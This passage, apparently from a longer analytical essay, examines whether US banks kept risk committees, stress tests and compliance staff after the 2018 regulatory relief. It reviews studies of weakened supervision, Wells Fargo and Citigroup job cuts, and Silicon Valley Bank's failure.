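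Bankers' comments from the time suggest that few boards wanted to give up their risk committees. Bank Director's *Here's What Bankers Are Asking About Risk Committees* (2018) reported on an industry conference held weeks after the law passed. Tom Richovsky, who chaired the audit committee of a $12.3 billion bank, said he did not know how the bank had managed before it had a risk committee. Rob Azarow, a lawyer at the conference, pointed out that the Federal Reserve could still require a bank of any size to have one, which gave boards another reason not to rush to disband theirs.

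Stress testing was less steady. In the 2019 survey, 60 percent of respondents from banks above $10 billion said their bank would keep testing in line with the old requirements. Almost a third expected to scale back, and 13 percent said their bank had changed its tests or was doing so. Wintrust, a $31 billion bank near Chicago, planned to keep its tests "for now".

A year later, in Bank Director's *2020 Risk Survey* (2020), only 7 percent of respondents from such banks said their bank had scaled back its stress tests, but 67 percent said it had modified them. About a quarter reported neither, far fewer than the 60 percent in the earlier survey who had planned to carry on as before. The two surveys may have reached different people, which could explain some of the difference.

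"Modified" is also vague. A bank might have replaced the Federal Reserve's scenarios with ones better suited to its own loans, or it might have run fewer scenarios with fewer staff. On these figures, the retention rate could be about 25 percent if only unchanged tests count, or above 90 percent if every test that a bank had not cut back counts. The higher figure probably overstates what survived, since a bank that had thinned out its tests might prefer to say it had modified them.

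Smaller banks are better evidence that stress tests have some value beyond compliance. More than three quarters of banks with less than $10 billion in assets ran an annual test in 2019, though no rule required it. Amalgamated Bank, with $4 billion in assets, used its results to set limits on the riskier parts of its loan book. Bryn Mawr Bank Corporation, with $4.7 billion, tested its commercial property loans every quarter and based its scenarios on those the Federal Reserve publishes each year for the largest banks. Testing is therefore cheaper for small banks while larger banks still face a mandate, because small banks can use the published scenarios.

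Stress testing has stayed common since then. In Bank Director's *2021 Risk Survey* (2021), more than 80 percent of respondents reported an annual test, and 60 percent of those had added or deepened scenarios because of Covid-19. The share running tests was nearly three quarters in 2025, according to Albany CEO's *Bank Director's 2025 Risk Survey* (2025), and 75 percent in January 2026. It barely changed between those last two surveys, even though the share of bankers who named regulation among their main worries fell from 55 to 28 percent. Since most of these bankers worked at banks that had never been required to run the tests, the figures are better evidence of whether banks keep up a voluntary practice when they worry less about regulation than of what banks do after a requirement is repealed.

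The later governance figures have the same problem. In Bank Director's *2022 Governance Best Practices Survey* (2022), 54 percent of 234 directors and chief executives said their board handled audit and risk in separate committees. In 2026, Bank Director found that 54 percent of respondents' banks employed a CRO. Only about one in eleven or twelve respondents in each survey came from a bank above $10 billion, so neither figure measures how many banks kept a practice after the requirement was lifted. Banks below $50 billion were not required to have a CRO even before the relief.

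CROs can also have very different jobs. In the 2019 survey, CROs at banks with more than $10 billion in assets worked only on risk, while those at smaller banks were more likely to have other duties. The CRO of Bank of Santa Clarita, which had $301 million in assets, was also responsible for compliance, information security and audit. A bank could halve the time its CRO spends on risk and still report in a survey that it has a CRO.

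### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows the same banks' committees from before the 2018 law to well after 2019. Such a study would not be hard to do, because listed companies describe their board committees in the proxy statement they send to shareholders before each annual meeting, usually with the members' names and the number of meetings. Balasubramanyan and colleagues collected this information by hand for 94 banks. A researcher could take every listed bank that had between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets in 2017, check its filings for 2020, 2023 and 2026, and compare it with banks that stayed above $50 billion throughout. The filings would also show whether a surviving committee met less often or lost its most experienced members, which would be early signs that the bank was keeping it in name only.

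Such a study would still have to allow for the threat of new rules. In October 2023, after that spring's bank failures, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to require risk committees again at the banks it supervises with more than $10 billion in assets. Bank Director's *Party Like It's 2010* put the number of affected banks at roughly 57. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2025, but for more than a year a bank that had dissolved its committee risked having to rebuild it. The only periods with neither a requirement nor a concrete plan to restore it were therefore from early 2020 to the autumn of 2023 and since the withdrawal in 2025. The pandemic covered much of the first period, when few boards would have wanted to be seen cutting risk oversight.

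### Whether required committees made banks safer

Whether a risk committee survives matters for safety only if the committee affects how the bank behaves. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested this by comparing the 14 large banks that had no risk committee when Dodd-Frank passed with the 38 that already had one. If committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the 14 banks that had to create one. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, but also looked at tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year.

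Risk fell sharply after 2010 both at banks with new risk committees and at banks that already had them, and if anything it fell further at the second group. The study found no sign that the new committees had helped. Comparing banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold also showed no sign of a benefit. When the study instead measured risk as the estimated probability that a bank would default within a year, some versions of the analysis showed a significant effect, but the comparison around the threshold did not.

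This is good evidence against a large effect, but it cannot rule out a modest one. Fourteen banks is a small group. Risk had also risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall afterwards, which could have hidden some benefit from the new committees. Changes to the law's other provisions in the same years may also have affected the two groups differently.

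The findings on chief risk officers are weaker still. Share prices at banks that had to appoint one became about 23 percent more volatile relative to the other banks. But only four banks had to do so, and the effect disappeared when the study excluded the crisis years of 2008 and 2009.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used a different measure and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their index of the strength of a bank's risk function combined six features, including the directors' financial expertise, how often the risk committee met, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. Between 1994 and 2009, banks with a stronger and more independent risk function had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans.

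The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. As Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out, Ellul and Yerramilli used such broad definitions that every bank in their sample had a risk committee in every year. A combined audit and risk committee counted, as did a bank-wide chief credit officer. Because the presence of a committee did not vary, Ellul and Yerramilli's result must come from differences in the strength of the risk function. A bank can comply with a mandate to have a committee without strengthening its risk function.

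It is less certain that strong risk functions caused the lower risk. A cautious chief executive might both pay the CRO well and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by using only the part of a bank's index that moved with its peers' indexes, reasoning that one bank's caution does not determine what its rivals do. But a bank and its rivals face the same markets and examiners, which could change both their risk functions and their risk-taking.

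### Voluntary and mandated adopters

Risk committees that boards chose to create might work better than those they had to create, if a committee's strength matters more than its presence. Stulz and colleagues compared large banks that set up a committee before 2010, whose adoption they treated as voluntary, with large banks that set one up later. In the 2022 version of the study, risk did not fall in either group after adoption.

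In the later version, which used a smaller sample, mandated committees still made no difference to risk. After voluntary adoption, banks lost less on their worst trading days, though their share prices became more volatile overall. The results on expertise were clearer. At voluntary adopters, bad loans were lower by 0.25 percent of the bank's assets when half the committee's members had a background in risk than when none did, a large difference given that bad loans averaged about 0.5 percent of assets at banks with committees in 2006. Shareholders of the voluntary adopters with more expertise also earned more for the risk they bore. At mandated adopters, more expertise went with higher loan losses and higher profits.

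The contrast appears in one version of the study and not in another, so it deserves some caution. The team tested many outcomes, and some would look significant by chance. It also defined expertise broadly enough to include a director with an MBA. The cutoff counts a bank that acted in late 2009 as a volunteer, even if its board was only anticipating the law. Of the 61 large banks in the sample in 2006, 24 had chosen to have a committee, and during the crisis in 2007 and 2008 they had neither lower risk nor fewer bad loans than the rest.

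In 2017, a year before the relief, Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees, 14 of them at banks, for more than two hours on average. None of the chairs, including those whose boards had created the committee because of Dodd-Frank, said that the board would hand risk back to the audit committee if the mandate ended. That matches the 93 percent in the survey two years later. The chairs dealt directly with their CROs, often by phone between meetings, and said that chief executives did not interfere.

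On average, though, the committees spent about 54 percent of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for an inspection or responding to the last one. One chair complained that regulators made the committee focus on less risky areas than it would have chosen. Another defended the time, saying that examiners checked the minutes for "credible challenge" to management and that this made directors more careful. If both are right, ending the mandate would free some of the committee's time for risks that directors consider more important, but would also remove a reason to question management thoroughly.

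The chairs also reported little conflict. They rated how often the committee disagreed with management over risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). Managers and directors may settle their differences before the meeting, as some chairs implied, or the committee may rarely object. The chairs had volunteered to discuss their own work and would naturally describe it as worthwhile, so the interviews are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

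### Useful, or cheap and harmless

Suppose a risk committee costs $200,000 a year in directors' fees and staff time. The bank will keep it whether it is worth $250,000 or $20 million, so a retention rate of 93 percent is consistent with either value.

Craig Sanders, a partner at the accounting firm that sponsored the 2019 survey, told Bank Director that low cost was one reason banks would continue stress testing. He said that it was not usually among the larger expenses in a bank's internal audit budget and that banks had already built the systems for it. He also doubted that many would abandon a committee they had already set up, and expected banks to want to conform to industry standards. His firm sells services to banks, but his claim about cost is plausible, and banks that wanted to conform would keep a committee whether or not it improved any decision.

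A risk committee costs a bank its members' fees and the profit from any business it stops. One that regularly blocks loans or lowers trading limits costs far more than the fees, so managers have a reason to want it gone. The committees that most easily survive repeal may therefore be the ones that do the least, because a committee that approves whatever management proposes costs only the fees. A post can similarly exist only on paper, as at Silicon Valley Bank, which went months without a CRO before it failed, although the rules required one.

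A committee may be useful to a bank without making it safer. Stulz and colleagues argue that a board which trusts its risk figures may reasonably decide to take more risk, so a finding that average risk did not change does not prove that the committees had no effect. Some may have led their banks to take more risk and others less. That would give shareholders a reason to keep a committee, but it would do little to reassure the public, which bears part of the loss when a large bank fails. Starting from this concern, the legal scholar David Wishnick asks in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* whether the Federal Reserve has used its powers to direct these committees towards controlling the risks that banks impose on others.

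There is at least some evidence that banks use the stress tests they keep. In Bank Director's 2026 survey, 38 percent of respondents whose banks ran annual tests said they had begun to manage certain commercial property loans more actively because of the latest results, and about 35 percent had changed their capital plans. In the 2025 survey, 53 percent had adjusted their plans for meeting withdrawals and other demands for cash. These are bankers' own accounts, and some would have made the same changes anyway, but they describe what banks did with the results. There is less evidence that surviving risk committees change decisions, and it comes mainly from the people who chair them.

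A proposed change for larger banks would be a harder test. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, holds those with at least $50 billion in assets to "heightened standards" for risk management, including an independent risk function and a written framework for controlling risk. In December 2025 it proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). Most of the banks that gained relief would still need a risk committee and a CRO, because the Federal Reserve requires both at their parent companies. The number of committees and CROs would therefore barely change, so researchers would have to look at the risk function's staff numbers and seniority, and at the CRO's pay.

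## Compliance budgets and staff when bank rules are relaxed

A compliance department costs a bank far more than a risk committee does, so its budget and staff numbers are a stricter test of what banks keep when the rules are relaxed.

### Spending and risk at 20 relieved banks

*Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) provides the best evidence on budgets. It compares 20 bank holding companies that had $50 billion to $250 billion in assets with 71 that had $10 billion to $50 billion, using quarterly accounts from the start of 2015 to the first quarter of 2020. The 2018 law lifted the enhanced standards for the first group.

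Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose compliance spending falls from 7 to 5 percent of expenses at the relieved banks after the law, and from 6 to 5 percent at the smaller banks. The smaller banks' share fell by 1 point without the relief, perhaps because software became cheaper, so the estimated effect of the law is only the other 1 point of the relieved banks' 2-point drop. This estimate is correct only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law.

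The study's main measure of risk is the growth of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to decide how much capital the bank needs. To calculate them, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a weight that is higher for riskier assets. Treasury bonds generally have a weight of zero, ordinary home mortgages 50 percent and most business loans 100 percent. A bank with $100 million of each therefore has $150 million in risk-weighted assets.

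The table gives the main estimates. The standard error measures each estimate's uncertainty, and an estimate about twice its standard error is only just distinguishable from zero.

| Measure | Average, all 91 banks | Change at relieved banks relative to the others | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in risk-weighted assets, per quarter | 2.47% | +1.95 points | 0.44 |
| Growth in assets with a 100% weight, per quarter | 2.57% | +3.33 points | 0.78 |
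| Profit as a share of shareholders' equity, per quarter | 2.28% | +0.24 points | 0.12 |
| Compliance spending as a share of non-interest expenses | 5.76% | −0.85 points | 0.42 |

The first estimate implies that risk-weighted assets at the relieved banks grew about 8 percentage points faster over a year than at the smaller banks. The result barely changed when the team matched each relieved bank with a similar smaller one, or left out banks close to the $50 billion line. The effect disappeared, as it should, when they tested a false passage date in late 2016. The last quarter in the data includes March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States and many companies drew on their credit lines, which could have affected the estimate. But a narrower comparison, covering only the four quarters on either side of the law, gave a larger effect of 2.45 points a quarter.

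Risk-weighted assets also grow when a bank makes more of the same loans, so faster growth does not necessarily mean the bank is riskier. The other estimates, however, suggest that the relieved banks became riskier as well as larger. Their assets in the riskiest of the three weight categories examined grew faster, while the study found no clear change in the two safer ones. Their capital also fell relative to their risk-weighted assets. Loans one to three months overdue rose slightly, though the evidence is weak, and there was no clear rise in loans overdue for longer. Few of the new loans had had time to go bad by early 2020.

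The study treats the smaller banks as unaffected by the law, although it eased their stress-test and risk-committee duties too. The comparison therefore captures only the effect of the additional relief that the larger banks received, and may understate the total effect of relief. Most of the larger banks had more than $100 billion in assets, if they resembled the group that the Congressional Research Service listed in 2017. The law did not exempt banks of that size until late 2019, so much of their response must have come from expecting relief or from examiners who had already eased off.

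### What the compliance figure leaves out

For a bank with $2 billion a year in non-interest expenses, a fall of 0.85 percentage points in the share spent on compliance saves $17 million a year. Relative to the average share of 5.76 percent, compliance spending fell by about 15 percent. However, the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no change to a fall of 1.7 points. Chronopoulos and colleagues report many robustness checks for risk-weighted assets but none for compliance spending. The journal version, *Regulatory oversight and bank risk* (2023), also concludes that compliance costs fell.

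Banks do not report a figure for compliance, so the study adds up three items that they do report: data processing, accounting and auditing, and consulting and advice. Some of this spending has little to do with regulation, such as data processing for customers' accounts or consultants hired to plan a merger. At least one in twenty of the quarterly figures is zero, although every bank of this size pays auditors. This is probably because banks have to itemise such costs on the reporting form only when they are large enough.

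The most serious gap is that none of the three items includes the pay of the bank's own compliance officers, risk analysts and lawyers. A bank that replaced its consultants with the same number of permanent staff would appear to have cut compliance, and halving the compliance department would not show up at all. Consultants are also easier to let go than employees, so banks may have cut them first after 2018. In that case, the three items would overstate the fall in total compliance spending.

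The share can also fall without any cuts, because it depends on total expenses. Over the eight quarters after the law, the relieved banks' risk-weighted assets were on average about 9 percent higher than if they had grown at the smaller banks' pace. If their total expenses were also 9 percent higher, but their compliance spending grew only as fast as at the smaller banks, the share would have fallen by almost half a percentage point, a little over half of the measured effect. Banks that grow after relief without adding compliance staff still devote a smaller part of their effort to compliance, but they have not cut their existing compliance work.

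The study also does not show that lower compliance spending led to the extra risk. Both came after the law, and a bank could have expanded its business lending because it faced lighter liquidity rules, regardless of what it spent on auditors.

### Compliance staff from 2010 to 2020

Compliance staff numbers would fill the gap, but US banks report only their total number of employees. The available counts and surveys each measure something slightly different.

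The economists Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated how much American employers pay staff to comply with government rules by combining records of who works at each site with descriptions of what each occupation does. They put it at 1.34 percent of the average firm's wage bill and found that the share rose between 2002 and 2014. Their data cover the build-up after Dodd-Frank but end before bank rules were relaxed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly count of compliance officers also covers the later period, and it rose from somewhat over 200,000 around 2010 to more than 300,000 by 2020. But that count includes officers at hospitals, manufacturers and government agencies, so banks could have cut several thousand jobs without changing the trend. Thomson Reuters' yearly Cost of Compliance survey is more relevant because it covers financial firms, but those firms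 are spread around the world and report only whether they expect their compliance teams to grow.

Together, these sources make a general collapse in compliance employment after 2018 very unlikely, but they cannot show whether banks' own compliance teams grew, stayed the same size or shrank slightly between 2017 and 2020.

Some managers wanted to cut compliance staff. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About 'Deregulation'*, Sparks (2019) quotes Richard Harvey, a former compliance officer at a community bank, whose managers had asked him why it was not a good time to do so. Harvey thought they had been reading the headlines. A yearly index of bankers' concern about risk and compliance, published by the software and information company Wolters Kluwer, fell 18 percent between 2017 and 2018, although nearly two thirds of respondents still rated their concern as high.

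Sparks edits the American Bankers Association's journal, and the association had reason to play down how much the 2018 law relaxed the rules. Several of the people he quotes also make their living from compliance. But they are right that the law left most of a compliance officer's daily work in place, including checks for money laundering and most consumer lending rules. A bank that no longer has to run a stress test can reassign a few modellers, but it still needs the people who check new customers' identities. Stephen Matteo Miller, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, counted words such as "shall" and "must" in the bank regulators' rules. Their number has grown by an average of 1.4 to 2.6 percent a year since 1970, depending on the agency, despite several rounds of loosening.

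### The job cuts of 2025 and 2026

The latest easing has come with much larger job cuts. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026) reported that the six largest US banks had 1.09 million employees at the end of 2025, about 10,600 (1 percent) fewer than a year before. The total does not separate risk and compliance from other work, so it does not show what share of the lost jobs was in those areas. Accounts from individual banks give a better idea of who left. Wells Fargo and Citigroup are the most useful because both had hired heavily to satisfy regulators.

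Both banks were under consent orders, which are binding agreements to fix problems that a regulator has found. Wells Fargo's most damaging order came in 2018, after its staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and it capped the bank at its size at the end of 2017. In May 2025 its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said the bank was spending $2 billion a year on risk and control work, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs*. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap that June. It ended the rest of the order on March 5, 2026, saying the bank's repairs had proved effective, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

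Wells Fargo had 215,000 employees when the cap ended. It had almost 211,000 at the end of September and just over 205,000 at the end of the year, according to Capital Brief. The loss of about 10,000 jobs in seven months nearly equals the combined net loss at all six banks for the whole year. In the fourth quarter, the bank set aside $612 million for severance, according to American Banker's *Strong consumer results push Wells Fargo profits higher*.

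Wells Fargo had been reducing its workforce for years before the cap ended, and the totals do not show which departments lost people, so they do not establish that the bank dismissed compliance staff as soon as regulators let it. *After the Scandal* (2025), a McGraw Hill teaching case, does list scaling back compliance staffing over time among the bank's plans. But the bank's choice of CRO suggests that it is not abandoning compliance. *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase* (Wack, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the bank gave the post to Scott Powell, whom Scharf had originally hired to help fix its regulatory problems. Powell will now run the function that has to maintain the repairs he worked on. His appointment is weak evidence of how many people he will have, and what happens to the $2 billion budget would be much better evidence.

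More is known about who left Citigroup (Citi). In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found that the bank had failed to build adequate risk management, internal controls and data governance, and imposed a consent order. Citi responded with a program it calls its "transformation". Butcher (2026), in *Citi has quietly cut 7,000 jobs this year*, reports that the bank's workforce grew from 210,000 at the end of 2020 to 240,000 two years later, as it added data experts and project managers. By mid-2026 it had fallen to 219,000, still 9,000 above the 2020 level.

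Much of that decline had little to do with finishing the repairs. By the end of 2025, Citi employed about 226,000 people, and two thirds of the fall from its peak headcount had already happened. Yet spending on the transformation did not peak until that year, when it reached $3.3 billion, according to the chief financial officer's presentation at Citi's *2026 Investor Day* (2026). The bank was also selling businesses in these years, which reduces headcount regardless of what happens to its risk function.

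The 7,000 jobs lost in the first half of 2026 are more relevant, because many belonged to people who had worked on the transformation. In a later article, *Citi's 2026 layoffs have been more frequent and widespread than we thought*, Butcher (2026) reports further cuts around September that were thought to include teams in regulatory reporting, risk, compliance, fraud detection and customer identity checks. She cites unnamed sources and does not say how many jobs each team lost.

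Citi made these cuts while it was still under orders from its regulators. The regulators lifted a 2024 addition to the order in December 2025, but the main orders were still in force in October 2026. The bank was then preparing an internal audit to give to regulators by early 2027, hoping to end the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

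### Finished projects, automation and relief

A bank repairing its controls needs some staff to build new systems, for example by replacing hundreds of inconsistent databases with one, and others to operate the controls afterwards by checking reports and questioning traders. The builders' pay is a set-up cost, and they can leave once the systems are finished without making the bank less safe. Cutting the staff who operate the controls reduces the safety investment, unless a machine does their work equally well.

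Of Citi's $3.3 billion in transformation spending in 2025, $1.6 billion is in a central cost line that Citi expects to disappear by 2028 as the programs finish. The other $1.7 billion is spread across the bank's businesses, where Citi plans to save through automation and AI but doesn't say how much. The end of one-off work would therefore remove nearly half of the peak budget. However, these spending plans don't show how many of the people who left in 2026 were project staff. The affected teams Butcher lists seem more likely to operate controls, although they may have included project staff too.

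The effect of automation on job cuts is harder to isolate. Citi has identified more than 100 processes to automate, and told Butcher that its cuts reflected technology, business needs and progress on the transformation, but did not say how much each contributed. Software replaced some of the lost jobs, others moved abroad, and some cuts involved both. For instance, Citi is hiring project managers in Costa Rica for its data governance work, so a layoff in Florida may not mean that the bank has stopped doing the work. When software takes over a check, headcount falls even though the bank still performs the check.

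A bank's regulators also decide when its repairs are finished, so the end of a project and regulatory relief are not fully separate causes of staff cuts. Jane Fraser, Citi's chief executive, said in July that the work was 90 percent done but that closing the orders was entirely up to the regulators. An agency that wants to reduce the burden on banks may accept a repair as complete when it would have rejected the same work five years earlier. The bank would then dismiss staff because the project had ended, but the project would have ended early because regulators had eased their demands.

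Citi plans to invest an additional $5 billion in its businesses by 2028, and American Banker's *Citi outlines branch plans, higher profits at investor day* identifies lower spending on the bank's risk overhaul as a major source of the funds. Each business therefore has a reason to want the savings to continue after the temporary work on the overhaul ends.

An error that became public in November 2026 shows how control staff can benefit the bank itself. Citi had understated the risk-weighted assets of its European trading unit by $35 billion, reportedly after using one of its own risk models instead of a standard one that regulators had approved. According to the press reports that Butcher cites in *This person at Citi must deserve a giant bonus this year*, the understatement came to 20 percent of the unit's risk-weighted assets, and a Citi employee found it before the regulators did. Citi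 could therefore correct the figures and add capital to the unit before a regulator found the problem. In *This could be good news for Citi people*, Butcher suggests that the episode may make the bank more careful about cutting control staff. Nothing published so far links the error to the job cuts, and it may have begun before them.

Citi's staffing after its regulatory orders end should help distinguish between these explanations. If the bank was mainly cutting staff who worked on the project to fix its controls, its risk and compliance teams should level off above their size in 2020, when regulators judged those controls inadequate. If the teams shrink below that size, the end of the project cannot be the only reason, and Citi would have to show that software now does the work of the missing staff.

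## What banks do when supervisors pull back

After 2018, the written rules for mid-sized banks became lighter at about the same time as examiners eased off, so either change could have caused the faster growth in risky assets that Chronopoulos and colleagues found at the relieved banks. Two studies of earlier decades can separate the two effects, because some banks lost their supervisors while the rules stayed the same. In the inequality for a firm's decision, p, the chance of paying the penalty, fell while the penalty F did not change.

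### A supervisor moves from Little Rock to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the country's savings and loan associations, or thrifts. The one in Little Rock covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas at a few months' notice and offered its employees little help with relocating. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and together they were responsible for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

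The supervisors who left had judged the quality of thrifts' loans and managers and pressed boards to fix problems. A separate group of federal examiners, who checked thrifts' books for breaches of the rules, lost fewer people, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, and visits that used to take several days often took less than a day. Supervision stayed weak until early 1986, when the other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for a six-week round of inspections.

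Congress had recently allowed thrifts to expand beyond home mortgages. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk as the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries that could enter businesses closed to the thrift itself. They used difference-in-differences to compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere.

| Outcome | Change in the affected district relative to other districts |
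|---|---|
| Risky property investments, average after the move | +3.5 to +5 points of assets |
| Risky property investments, by the end of 1985 | more than +7 points of assets |
| Total assets | 15% to 21% higher |
| Reported capital | +0.2 to +0.4 points of assets |
| Capital without items such as goodwill and deferred losses | about −1 point of assets |

These thrifts had padded their reported capital with accounting items that could not absorb losses, so they seemed to have become safer when judged by that figure alone. Thrifts' reported capital averaged only about 3.5 percent of assets by the mid-1980s, so modest losses on the extra loans could have bankrupted many of them.

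The reason for the move helps rule out other explanations. Texas had sought the office since the 1950s, and the official case for Dallas was based on its transport links, not on the condition of the region's thrifts. Federally chartered thrifts followed the same rules everywhere, and risky investments had followed similar trends inside and outside the district in the year before the move.

Oil was important to much of the region, so it could still confound the comparison. To address this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared thrifts in Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. The Arkansas thrifts still took on more risk. They also ran the test on commercial banks of similar size and business, which other agencies supervised, and found no change in risky lending. The timing is also consistent with an effect of supervision, because the thrifts stopped adding extra risk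 when the borrowed staff arrived.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the additional risk caused about 24 failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others because it assumes that risky assets raised the chance of failure in this district as much as they did elsewhere. The journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also concludes that weaker oversight led to more failures and made each one more expensive.

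A smaller cut in supervision today would probably have a weaker effect. These thrifts lost nearly all their supervisors just after Congress had given them new ways to take risks. They also had little capital to lose, though better-capitalised thrifts in the district added as much risk as the others.

### National banks after a field office closes

The OCC supervises national banks through more than 60 field offices. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examines what banks did after their nearest office closed, using the agency's internal telephone directories to trace the offices from 1984 to 2014. Banks that lost their nearest office lost much less supervision than the thrifts did, because examiners from a larger office nearby took over.

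The effects were correspondingly smaller. In an earlier version, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) found that the ratio of a bank's core capital (mostly shareholders' equity) to its assets fell by 2.3 percent relative to other national banks. In a stricter comparison with banks in the same metropolitan area, the drop was 3.7 percent, enough to lower a ratio of 8 percent to about 7.7 percent. The change appeared after about a year and lasted more than four years.

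Banks made this change deliberately. Their loan losses did not rise, but they raised dividends by 10 percent relative to other banks, paying out money that could have absorbed future losses. Failures increased two to three years after a closure. The estimates imply roughly one extra failure a year for every 500 to 800 affected banks.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), a summary by the same team, explains that the OCC usually merged a small office into a larger neighbour when the larger one was losing business. This reduces the concern that offices closed because local banks were in trouble, which would distort the comparison. The stricter comparison also covers banks that report to the same office in the same quarter, which holds the local economy and the office's resources constant. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does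 not supervise, showed no effect. When the OCC opened an office, nearby national banks increased their capital by a similar amount.

Gopalan and colleagues attribute the effect to distance, arguing that examiners farther away learn less about what a bank's accounts leave out. Their evidence for this explanation is less consistent. In the 2017 version, they could not distinguish the additional effect of a longer drive from zero for banks as a whole. Officials in Washington could also see every bank's capital ratio in its regular reports. The effect may instead have come from losing local supervisors, who often pressed banks to hold more capital than the minimum.

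Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found a similar pattern in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. They also found that banks whose local regulatory office had closed had larger loan losses and failed more often during the financial crisis, in 2008 and 2009. Lim and colleagues conclude that nearby supervisors make banks recognise losses sooner and limit large payouts to shareholders.

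Both teams also found that affected banks lent more, but that alone is weak evidence of recklessness. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that thrifts also increased small business lending, by roughly 10 percent, when they came under stricter supervisors after Congress abolished their old regulator. The lower capital and higher dividends are therefore better evidence that banks became less cautious.

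These studies did not examine the banks' risk functions. A bank can raise its dividend or make riskier loans without closing a committee or dismissing anyone, so counts of committees and staff would not show the responses the studies measured.

### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its controls

Silicon Valley Bank is the best-documented recent case because the Federal Reserve published much of its normally confidential supervisory record on the bank after it failed. The Federal Reserve announced the results of its review, led by Michael Barr, in April 2023 (Federal Reserve, 2023).

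Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). That July, the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve estimates that this delayed closer scrutiny of the bank by at least three years. The bank passed $100 billion in 2020 and $200 billion in 2021.

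Examiners spent fewer hours on the bank each year from 2017 to 2019, even as it grew. They rated its management satisfactory, although in April 2020 they also told the bank that its risk function was immature and lacked authority, tools and resources.

The bank moved into the more intensive program in February 2021, but the Federal Reserve had no plan for the handover and assembled the new team only after the move. An examination that began in August found basic weaknesses in how the bank prepared for withdrawals. The team considered downgrading the bank that autumn, but colleagues had rated it satisfactory only months earlier, and officials wanted more evidence. In May 2022 supervisors told the bank that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were inadequate. They lowered its ratings that August.

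By then the bank had no chief risk officer (CRO). Its chief executive had said in February 2022 that he intended to replace the CRO, who left in April, and the search for a successor lasted until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that the Fed's rules required a CRO, but supervisors decided not to cite a violation because the bank was looking for a replacement.

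The bank also had a growing problem with interest rates. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Among other measures of this risk, the bank estimated how a change in rates would affect the value of what it owned minus what it owed. The estimated effect had exceeded the bank's own limit most of the time since September 2020.

In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption in this model instead of reducing the risk. It assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, so a rise in rates reduced the modeled value of those deposits by more and offset more of the loss on its bonds. The calculated risk fell, but the bank still owned the same bonds. Between March and July it also removed its hedges, contracts that protected its income against rising rates, because managers were more worried about falling rates.

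It treated its liquidity stress test in a similar way. At the end of August, the test showed the bank about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October it changed two assumptions, which reduced the calculated need by about $13 billion. The bank also took some steps to raise cash but had not finished them by March 2023.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and the state regulator closed the bank the day after that. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 supervisory findings since 2019, and 31 were still open.

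Supervisors told the reviewers they had been under pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they believed policymakers would not support it. Senior officials had also worried that supervisors would apply the stricter standards before the bank reached $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve found it "difficult to judge" how much these changes mattered, but concluded that they played a part.

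### How much the relaxed rules contributed

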